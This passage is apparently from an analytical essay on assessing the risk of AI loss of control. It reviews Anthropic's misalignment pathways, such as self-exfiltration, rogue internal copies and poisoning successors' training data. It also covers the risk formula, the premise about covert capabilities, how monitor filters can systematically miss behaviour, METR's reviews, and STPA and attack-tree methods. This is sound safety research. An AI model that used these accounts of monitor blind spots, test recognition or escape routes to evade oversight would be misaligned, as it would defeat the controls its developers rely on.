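3. leaves weaknesses in code that later misaligned models could use
4. corrupts the training data of later models
5. copies itself out of the company and operates on its own
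6. keeps an unauthorised copy running inside the company
7. undermines research at other large AI developers
8. undermines decisions in major governments

The tree for $G$ covers only two of Anthropic's eight pathways. An agent that keeps running on its company's own machines is following pathway 6, and one that pays for compute elsewhere is close to pathway 5. The other six don't require an unauthorised process, because the model can do the harm while carrying out assigned work.

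Pathways 3 and 4 also link one model's tree to its successor's. If a model corrupts its successor's training data, it may raise the probability that the successor has a harmful goal, which is leaf M in the successor's tree. An analyst who draws a separate tree for each model would see a higher probability for M but not the cause.

Anthropic narrowed the kind of behaviour that counts between February and August. The February definition included models that inadvertently alter research results, and listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes. The August analysis excludes careless code and honest mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the August scope too narrow, because most of the harm in a recent series of failures at OpenAI was a side effect of what the models were trying to do.

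The August definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz reproduces, applies to a single computation inside a model. The computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The definition would probably cover an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish a job, but probably not one that breaks the rule because a summary of its task left the rule out, as in the Tencent experiments.

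### How Anthropic adds up the risk

Anthropic defines the risk, $R$, as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after safeguards have done what they can. It has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{uncovered}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The covered part is harm from unintended misalignment through the eight pathways, and the uncovered part is harm from such misalignment through any other pathway. The engineered part is misalignment that a person or an AI system introduces deliberately, for example by planting training data.

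Anthropic then divides the covered part into three kinds of misalignment:

- **Known** misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have.
- **Unknown pervasive** misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or tests should reveal it.
- **Unknown context-dependent** misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and tests to miss.

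The two unknown kinds count only if they are severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways. For each kind $k$, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

$$R_k = P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, $H_k$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. The claims about these factors come to roughly this:

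| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (claim 4) | Low in combination with probability (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

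The plus signs correspond to OR gates and the multiplication signs to AND gates. Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition, but they do not help much if nobody can measure the factors.

They also divide the risk differently from an attack tree. The items in a tree are things the adversary does or needs, while "known" and "unknown" describe what the analyst has found. If Anthropic discovered a hidden tendency in the model, that tendency would move to another row of the table even though the model hadn't changed. One advantage of this division is that misalignment nobody has found yet gets its own rows.

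The drawback is that the formula leaves out the eight pathways. They determine what counts as covered, and Anthropic assesses each of them separately in prose, but the formula contains no attack steps. It therefore can't be used to derive minimal attacks or to work out which single safeguard would block the most pathways.

The line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is also not always clear. Mowshowitz points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in every test and badly throughout real use. By Anthropic's definition, its misalignment is context-dependent because the tests would miss it, even though the bad behaviour would be common. Mowshowitz suspects that this kind may be the more dangerous of the two.

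### Pathways that nobody listed

Anthropic rates the risk outside these eight pathways as low because it claims its threat modelling is sufficient. It argues that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight pathways, and that each is either unlikely to happen or likely to be stopped by a safeguard in time.

Many attack trees lack the explicit term for everything else that this one includes. But the same people wrote the list and rated this term, and the car experiment suggests that they made it too small.

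Mowshowitz objects that good defences against the eight listed pathways are evidence about unlisted ones only if nobody designed the defences with those eight in mind. Machine-learning researchers keep some test questions out of the training data for the same reason. Anthropic's monitors look specifically for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways, so they could perform much better on those eight than on a ninth.

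The monitors also look for more general signs of trouble, such as deceiving users, weakening security and making agents harder to observe. These signs could also reveal an unlisted pathway. Mowshowitz would have the monitors look for anything they cannot explain, too.

Anthropic rates the engineered part low because deliberately building in a capable hidden flaw without detection would be difficult, and few people have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz doubts that the argument about motive is enough, because someone who introduced a flaw for a limited purpose could cause a catastrophe without intending to.

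### One premise under most of the claims

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. This claim supports the ones that correspond to factors in the formula, though it has no factor of its own. It supports them because, for many of them, Anthropic reasons that a certain kind of misalignment is probably absent or rare since it has not seen any.

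How much a clean test result is worth depends on the premise. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has pervasive misalignment. If the model cannot hide it, tests would reveal it 95% of the time, and a clean result lowers the suspicion to:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9} \approx 0.0055$$

If the model can hide it, and tests would reveal it only 10% of the time, the same clean result lowers the suspicion only to 9.1%. These figures are invented, but it is typical for tests that are almost conclusive when the model can't hide it to be nearly worthless when it can.

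Covert capabilities would weaken the safeguards too, because a model that can fool a test can probably fool a monitor. Suppose safeguards fail to prevent the harm 30% of the time if the model lacks these capabilities and 80% of the time if it has them. With a 5% chance that it has them, the probability that the model has undetected misalignment and that the safeguards fail is:

$$0.95 \times 0.0055 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.091 \times 0.8 \approx 0.0052$$

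That is about three times the 0.0017 an analyst would get by assuming the premise holds. Averaging each factor over the two cases before multiplying gives 0.0032, which is still too low because the premise is a shared cause that affects more than one factor. As with the incomplete activity record in the coding agent's tree, the remedy is to calculate the total separately for the case where the premise holds and the case where it doesn't, then weight each total by the probability of that case. Anthropic would therefore have to estimate the probability that its first claim is true.

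According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. A similar premise, that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment, was the third of four claims in Anthropic's February report.

Most of the evidence for the premise is that models perform badly when researchers ask them to reason without writing it out, leave things out of their written reasoning, or disguise their actions. But a model that was good at these tasks might perform badly on purpose, so the tests partly assume what they are meant to establish. Mowshowitz is somewhat reassured by evidence from the models' internals, and thinks the premise is probably true for now.

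Detection requires a model to leave visible evidence and a company to examine it, and Anthropic's first claim covers only whether the model leaves evidence. Mowshowitz cites an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed this only in a later review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

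Anthropic's main automated monitors and its automated code reviewer all run on Claude models, and Claude also reviewed the risk assessment. A blind spot shared by many Claude models could weaken all of these safeguards at once. Claude's review did raise a useful concern, that models might have learned to do well specifically on the alignment tests. But it is not independent in the way a review by another company's model or by outside experts would be.

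### Whether the safeguards would notice

For harm that the company could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to act many times to do catastrophic damage, that many of those actions would happen in view of the monitors, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem before the damage became catastrophic. All four steps must hold for the defence to work, so they form an AND gate with the defender in the attacker's place.

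The argument is strong because the attempts are repeated. A monitor with only a 10% chance of detecting each attempt has a 96% chance of detecting at least one of 30 attempts, if they are independent. The weakness is again the assumption of independence.

Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that filters out false alarms. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. How serious this is depends on whether the losses are random. The next table assumes a 10% detection rate before the filter, a filter that loses half of the true cases, and an agent that repeats one kind of behaviour:

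| What the filter loses | Chance of detection in 30 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| A random half of the true cases | 79% | 99% |
| Always the same half of the kinds of behaviour | 48% | 50% |

Systematic losses prevent detection however long the agent continues, whereas random losses only delay it. A tester from METR looked for weaknesses in the monitors and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. How reassuring this is depends on how severe the known weaknesses are.

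Mowshowitz also doubts that one detection would lead to a fix. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, and an early sign of something worse might look the same. The analyst could represent this with a separate leaf for "staff recognise what the alarm means".

Repetition does not help against irreversible harm, because one success may be enough to cause it. Anthropic treats this case separately. It argues that such harm would most likely follow pathway 5 or 6, and that the company would probably detect and contain either one. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself to outside systems, or limit the damage if it did.

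For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Mowshowitz thinks even this claim is too strong. Misalignment that is widespread and unknown has by definition gone undetected in every test so far, and whatever hid it from the tests would also help it get past the safeguards. In the formula, $U_k$ is the share of harm not prevented given that the misalignment has stayed hidden. That condition is easy to forget when a separate claim supports each factor.

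### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and, according to Mowshowitz, cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic still believed that its arguments probably supported "very low", but it raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of them, not because its formula gave a higher result. Ord and colleagues recommend making an allowance for the chance that an argument is flawed, and Anthropic did this in words instead of numbers.

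Anthropic could hardly have chosen "very low", though, given its own claims. It rated both the uncovered and the engineered parts as low, and a sum of harms cannot be smaller than its largest part. Mowshowitz points this out for the engineered part. MATRA's rule for combining graded ratings also gives "low" for the August claims.

Mowshowitz doubts that the grades have strict definitions, and leans towards calling the risk "medium". Without definitions, a move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. An outsider cannot compare the rating with another company's, or check it later against what happened.

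METR has reviewed several of these assessments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour, so they could have missed similar behaviour. METR also judged several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

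METR added that it was more confident because the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is useful, but it is available only after release. It also provides little information about the next model, or about a model that would wait for a better opportunity to act.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on the risk that AI would automate research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". METR's review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

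METR checked the part of the August report on misalignment less thoroughly than the part on automated research, for which it had extensive data that Anthropic has not published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked for METR from the internal report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up their verdict as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low. The premise about covert capabilities would benefit from a review with the same access to data as the automated research part, because so much depends on it.

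Across these reviews, METR accepts Anthropic's ratings more readily than the arguments for them. It can do so because the reviewers have their own reasons for thinking that current models are not very dangerous. Their agreement with a rating is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's method works, and the method will matter more once the reviewers' own reasons no longer hold.

### Other developers and the European Union

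METR also studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risk of rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without the company's permission. This risk is close to pathway 6 and to the root $G$. Such a narrow root makes it easier to ask four companies the same questions, but it leaves out most of Anthropic's other pathways.

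OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks on capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The capabilities most closely related to loss of control, including long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards, were "research categories" without thresholds.

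The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework did include thresholds for misalignment. A model reaches the lower one when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind thus treats the arrival of such capabilities as a reason to add safeguards, while Anthropic, in its first claim, uses their absence as a reason to trust its other evidence.

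In an attack tree, a capability threshold would concern one leaf or a small group of leaves. Unlike a tree, a threshold specifies when a company should act. But it omits the other conditions for harm, such as opportunity, propensity and the failure of particular safeguards. Two companies whose models cross the same threshold could face very different risks if one gives its agents far more access.

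Besides setting a threshold, developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to building scenarios for loss of control and three other risks, modelling those risks with state-of-the-art methods, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimates may be numbers, grades or descriptions, so the Code allows both an attack tree with calculated probabilities and an argument like Anthropic's.

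In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose an intermediate method. The assessor goes through the aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor then assigns each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind these choices.

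The search can start from the system as well as from the harm, so it may find routes that someone working backwards from a single root would miss. The bands have an advantage over Anthropic's grades because they tie each rating to a stated range that a second assessor can dispute. But the ratings can still be dependent. If the assessor bases twenty ratings on the same tests, and a model has learned to recognise those tests, all twenty could be too low.

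## Hazard analysis of the whole organisation

Some safety engineers think it is wrong to start with what a model might do, which is the focus of attack trees, capability thresholds and Anthropic's pathways. They think people lose control of a system because their arrangements for controlling it are inadequate, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, give the example of a digital controller in a nuclear plant that shuts the reactor down whenever the pressure passes a limit. During start-up, the operators expect the pressure to pass that limit and consider it acceptable, but the controller still shuts the reactor down. Nothing has broken, so an analyst who looks only for broken parts will find no cause.

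### How STPA works

The main method built on this view is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004. Simon Mylius applied it to an AI developer's coding agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). It has four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the outcomes to prevent, and the states of the system that would lead to them under bad enough conditions.
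2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. It gives orders, called control actions, and receives feedback about the thing it controls.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst asks how it could lead to a hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why an unsafe action might occur, or why a correct order might have no effect.

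A coding agent has two roles in such a diagram, because engineers control the agent and the agent controls the code it writes.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For an order to pause the coding agent, they might look like this:

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is damaging the company's code and nobody pauses it |
| Given when it should not be | Staff pause the agent halfway through a legitimate database change and leave the data corrupted |
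| Given too early, too late or out of order | The pause comes after a harmful change has gone live |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Staff restart the agent before they know what went wrong |

An attack tree would probably omit the needless pause, since it is not a step in an attack. But such a pause can weaken control, because staff who have raised a false alarm may hesitate before ordering the next pause.

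### A pause that arrives too late

Suppose the coding agent starts on a harmful change that will go live in 60 minutes. An alert takes 30 minutes to reach a reviewer, who needs 20 minutes to read the agent's work. A manager takes 25 minutes to approve a pause, which takes effect 5 minutes later. These times are invented. The pause takes:

$$30 + 20 + 25 + 5 = 80 \text{ minutes}$$

Everyone has followed the procedure and the order to pause is correct, but it arrives 20 minutes late. Making the alert 10 minutes faster would still leave the order 10 minutes late. Letting the reviewer order the pause without a manager would cut the total to 55 minutes, which is soon enough.

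With these delays, the pause fails every time, even when nothing breaks down. An analyst who considered only breakdowns would put the chance of failure at just $1 - 0.99^4 \approx 4\%$, assuming the alert, the reviewer, the manager and the pause command each work 99% of the time and fail independently.

STPA also directs the analyst to four places where the cause might be:

- **The decision:** the reviewer has the right information, but the approval procedure is slow.
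- **The feedback:** the alert waits in a queue behind hundreds of others.
- **The delivery:** the reviewer sends the order promptly, but it goes to the wrong copy of the agent.
- **The response:** the agent pauses, but automated systems have already picked up its change.

An attack tree could include a leaf for "the pause arrives too late", but STPA requires the analyst to ask about timing for every order, so the analyst is less likely to forget it. A twenty-minute delay makes no difference to the root $G$, which requires the agent to run for a month, but it is decisive if the root is harmful code going live.

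### Three methods applied to one laboratory

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to analyse a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human code review, restricted environments for some agents and a process for handling incidents, and asked what could still go wrong.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing controllers, orders and feedback. The researchers combined developers' published safety documents and current law into one such plan, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge of them. Four responsibilities have no named holder:

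- maintaining the rules on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The same problem affects four safeguards, including the restricted environments. The documents describe how each safeguard enforces its rules, but not who writes the rules or who notices when they have become too loose.

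Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Their table is less clear, because it gives an executive safety officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" deployment. The clearer gap is that nobody is named as having authority over an emergency pause.

These are gaps in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may well have filled them internally. Combining several companies' documents could also hide gaps, since one company's text may supply what another's lacks.

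In their STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent itself. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and another instance sorted them into 35 types. Several involve delays like the one in the example, and slow responses also played a part in the incidents of July 2026. The researchers treat the scenarios as candidates to check, not as a complete list.

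The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways in which ordinary variation in several connected activities can add up to a serious problem. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift.** Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and reviewers face more code in the same hours. The same pressure for productivity loosens all the safeguards together.
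- **A new model.** An upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitors remain tuned to the old model.
- **Saturation.** The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work.
- **Anchoring.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

None of these patterns requires a misaligned agent, so FRAM is useful for analysing passive loss of control. But it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to its safeguards. It also relies on observing real work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should happen.

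### Causes around the control loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which shares an author with the study by Carlucci and colleagues, sorts possible causes by the part of the control loop in which they arise. It covers a simple case in which people control a system that contains an AI model:

| Part of the loop | Example of a cause |
|---|---|
| How the controller decides | People know they should switch the system off but depend on it too much |
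| What the controller believes | People think the model is less capable than it is, or trust tests that it has learned to recognise |
| The system under control | The model has other goals and obeys only orders that do not interfere with them |
| The channels for orders and feedback | Feedback is missing, delayed or false |

In the coding agent's tree, a harmful goal is a single leaf, M. In this account, the company's beliefs about the model also matter. A model with a known bad tendency may be fairly safe if the company restricts it accordingly, but the same tendency is much more dangerous in a model the company trusts.

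The account also describes how control can weaken without an accident. A company may relax its rules after a year without incidents, even though that year may have been luck. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. Responding only to that event leaves the causes in place, so the researchers recommend regular audits and checks whenever the system changes.

The paper tries the framework on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. It leaves out groups of agents and self-modifying models, does not compare STPA with other methods, and says that no method can guarantee finding every hazard.

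### How far the case against trees goes

Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside because the method traces harm to failed components and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Attack trees avoid part of this objection because their leaves are steps and conditions, which don't have to be failures. For example, the coding agent could buy compute from a budget it has permission to spend, and every component would have worked. Organisational weaknesses such as "nobody maintains the access rules" can also be leaves.

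Drift is harder to represent. Suppose the compute branch and the failures of monitoring and human review each become 5% more likely every month, relative to the month before. $P(G)$ rises by about 16% a month, which might not alarm anyone, but after a year it has grown by a factor of:

$$(1.05^{12})^3 \approx 5.8$$

That raises it from 0.0019 to 0.011. An analyst who recalculated the tree every month would see the rise, but could not have predicted it from the tree. The tree cannot show that a quiet month leads to laxer review the next month, which makes trouble harder to notice.

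They argue against using numbers because measurable steps, precedents and mature tests are lacking. This is a strong reason to distrust a single probability for the root, but a weaker reason to distrust probabilities for some of the leaves, since a developer can plant misbehaviour and count how often its monitor misses it.

Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their hazards, because estimates from public documents would look more reliable than they are. They leave the ranking to developers, who have incident histories and data on monitoring and review, so their objection is mainly to outsiders' estimates. Until someone ranks the hazards, a company with 35 types of scenario has little guidance on which to address first.

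The lists also depend on who makes them. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which open judgements to inspection but don't remove the need for them. Attack trees have the same weakness, so it is no reason to prefer either method.

### What happens when people use both

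The most direct comparison is *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*. In it, 21 students in three groups analysed train doors, car brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method on each system. One of the methods was failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure.

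| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |

STPA took longest but still produced the most requirements per minute. However, the shares add up to 100%, and they would add up to more if the groups had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each only once. The figures therefore measure how much each method produced, but are of little use for judging overlap. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and there were only nine group sessions.

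In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) measured the overlap between the hazards each method found in a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. By their count, 13 were the same, eight came only from FMEA and nine only from STPA. The formula for two independent teams gives $21 \times 22 / 13 \approx 36$ hazards in total, or about six that both analyses missed. But a different person applied each method, so some of the difference in results may come from the people.

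Other tests give STPA qualified support. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA, FRAM and two other methods with a benchmark analysis. STPA performed best, but again each method had only one analyst. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) found that STPA identified the most risks of three methods, but its accuracy was only weak to moderate, as was its consistency when the same person repeated the analysis. There is less evidence for FRAM. *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) noted that nobody had formally tested FRAM's reliability or validity.

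These studies suggest that a second method finds hazards the first one misses, although none of them involved a misaligned agent or compared STPA with an attack tree. An industry comparison of six approaches, summarised in a document from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also concluded that no single method was sufficient.

### Unsafe actions as leaves

Williams and Clark use STPA to find unsafe control actions, add these to a fault tree as new leaves, and calculate the minimum cut sets as usual. They tried this on an imaginary but realistic cooling system for a nuclear plant, which fails only if both steam generators are lost. The number of cut sets rose from 36 to 256, and 100 of the new ones contained no hardware failure.

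The rise looks more dramatic than it is. The figures fit a tree in which each generator had six ways to fail and STPA added ten more. Since both have to fail, the AND gate combines every way of losing one with every way of losing the other:

$$(6 + 10)^2 = 36 + 120 + 100 = 256$$

The number of cut sets does not measure risk, and Williams and Clark did not assign probabilities to the cut sets. The combined tree also helped rule out components, because eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set.

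The same approach would work for the coding agent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nobody has clear authority to stop it, and that both the monitor's alerts and the human reviewers depend on such a person. The missing authority is then a shared cause, and the chance that both safeguards fail rises from 0.06 to:

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.107$$

$P(G)$ rises from 0.0019 to 0.0034. If the monitor can stop the agent by itself, the new leaf affects only human review, and $P(G)$ is 0.0023. The control structure would show which version is right, because it records who can give each order.

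A company could keep such a tree current by using the operational measures that Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report regularly, such as the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They propose giving auditors the full figures in confidence and publishing only summaries, since the details could help an attacker.

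## How well such models have predicted attacks and accidents

A company that updates its tree every month still needs to know whether to believe it. When people say that such a model works, they may mean any of four things:

- **Readability:** people who did not draw the diagram can understand it.
- **Agreement:** experts who study the same system reach similar conclusions.
- **Ranking:** the events that the model rates as likelier do happen more often.
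- **Calibration:** its probabilities match frequencies, so that events with a predicted chance of 10% happen about one time in ten.

Only ranking and calibration are forms of predictive validity, the degree to which a model's predictions match what later happens. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an attack tree gives a 2% chance of escape for one agent and 1% for another, when the true figures are 20% and 10%. The ranking is correct, so a company using the tree would restrict the riskier agent first, but both estimates are only a tenth of the true probabilities.

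### Can people read the diagrams?

Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Attack Graphs and Fault Trees*, gave 63 people either a fault tree or an attack graph and tested how well they could recall, understand and apply it. Those given attack graphs did better. People with a background in computer science outscored people without one on both diagrams. The researchers adapted the attack graph notation for the study, so the result may not hold for other notations.

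The gap between the two backgrounds may have come from the labels. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, point out that two of the fault trees in that experiment used labels that look like program code. They chose attack-defence trees with everyday wording for their own study. They gave the same 90-minute lecture to two groups of undergraduates, 53 studying computer science and 49 mostly studying law, governance and policy. The computer science students had three years of programming experience on average, and the others had under three months.

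| Topic of the questions | Limited technical background | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 91% correct | 89% correct |
| Leaves | 40% | 70% |
| Safeguards | 51% | 61% |
| Attack routes | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of detail | 26% | 37% |

Only the difference on leaves was statistically significant, and Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that a short lecture is enough for both groups. But while nearly everyone could find the root, most answers about attack routes were wrong in both groups. Readers need to be able to trace those routes to check a minimal attack.

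The students did better at drawing trees from written scenarios. Of these trees, 64% matched the original on seven counts, such as the numbers of nodes and gates, and the groups did almost equally well. But the students did this as graded homework with four weeks to finish, and those who took part had somewhat better course grades than those who did not. Schiele and Gadyatskaya also counted any node with two parents as a mistake because their notation forbids it, though an analyst may need such a node to show a shared cause.

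*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 computer science students and academics after they watched a training video. They averaged 78% on true-or-false questions about abstract trees, 91% on yes-or-no questions about realistic ones, and 61% on tasks that required them to change a tree. Their overall average was 77%, significantly above the 60% that two of the researchers had chosen as a sufficient score. *Evaluating the Understandability and User Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* reports similar results from a repeat with 49 people.

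The pass mark was lower than it sounds, because someone who guesses gets half of the true-or-false and yes-or-no questions right. If people either know an answer or guess, a score $s$ on such questions corresponds to real knowledge of:

$$\frac{s - 0.5}{0.5}$$

That lowers 78% to 57% and 91% to 81%. Guessing contributes little to the score for changing a tree, which was the only one of the three not significantly above 60%. This is a practical weakness, since somebody has to change the coding agent's tree whenever the agent's permissions change.

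People also have to learn a new notation for almost every diagram. *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2019) examined more than 180 published diagrams and found over 75 ways of drawing attack graphs and over 20 ways of drawing attack trees. Very few of the attack graphs showed whether a step needs all of its conditions or only one. In the coding agent's tree, that difference changed the number of minimal attacks.

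In *Evaluating practitioner cyber-security attack graph configuration preferences* (2018), 212 lecturers, students and practitioners chose between diagram layouts. They preferred events to run from top to bottom, whereas events in an attack tree run from bottom to top. Participants didn't have to answer questions about the diagrams, so the study didn't test whether the preferred layout was easier to understand.

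There is some evidence that drawing attack trees also helps people think. Schiele and Gadyatskaya cite an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which attack trees worked better than misuse cases, which are diagrams of how a hostile user might interact with a system. Karpati and colleagues found much the same with industry practitioners. But a tree can be easy to read and help people come up with ideas even if all its numbers are wrong.

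### Agreement with experts

The Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL) is a tool that calculates the chance that attacks on an organisation's computers will succeed. Its developers, Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm (2013), found its assessments about as reasonable and correct as a security professional's.

In a later test, Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024) compared human experts with attack simulations built in coreLang, a language for modelling computer systems. On average the simulations gave better assessments than the experts, though some experts did better on particular questions. Both did significantly better than random guessing.

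That result is stronger than agreement alone, because the random guesses show that the questions could separate good answers from bad ones. But Katsikeas and colleagues were testing coreLang, which they had created, and they state in *coreLang validation*, the project's web page, that they expected the simulations to do at least as well as the experts. The comparison also used training data for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Training exercises usually have an intended way in, unlike real networks.

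Agreement with experts is good evidence that a tool is accurate only if the experts have a good record themselves. A tool that matched the mechanics in the car experiment would have neglected the missing branches as they did. The people who would check a loss-of-control tree have mostly read the same few reports as the people who drew it, so they are likely to approve of its contents and miss what it leaves out.

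### MulVAL against two teams of attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared the output of MulVAL, which builds attack graphs from facts and rules, with what attackers did. They knew of no earlier study that had tested an attack graph tool this way. The closest had used seven servers and checked only that MulVAL's results changed sensibly when the servers changed.

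The test covered 199 virtual machines in eight fictional organisations. Scripts simulated the staff, following the recorded habits of 17 office workers, except that they opened every attachment and clicked every link. MulVAL's input came from configuration files and a vulnerability scanner, which searches machines for known weaknesses. MulVAL found 495,360 attack paths.

Two teams of Swedish defence specialists then had 48 hours in November 2012 to find secret keys hidden somewhere in the networks. They used only publicly available tools. They logged 134 attempts to break in, and took full control of 40 machines:

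| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Attackers took full control | They did not | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

Attackers were more than three times as likely to compromise a machine that MulVAL had labelled impossible as one it had labelled possible. The labels matched the outcome for 91 of the 199 machines, or 46%, whereas labelling every machine impossible would have been correct for 80% of them.

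The top row is weaker evidence than the bottom row. A team that fails to take a machine in two days has not shown that nobody could, and the teams rarely tried the more reliable attacks that MulVAL had listed. In the bottom row, a single success is enough to refute "impossible", and defenders rely on that label when deciding what to leave alone.

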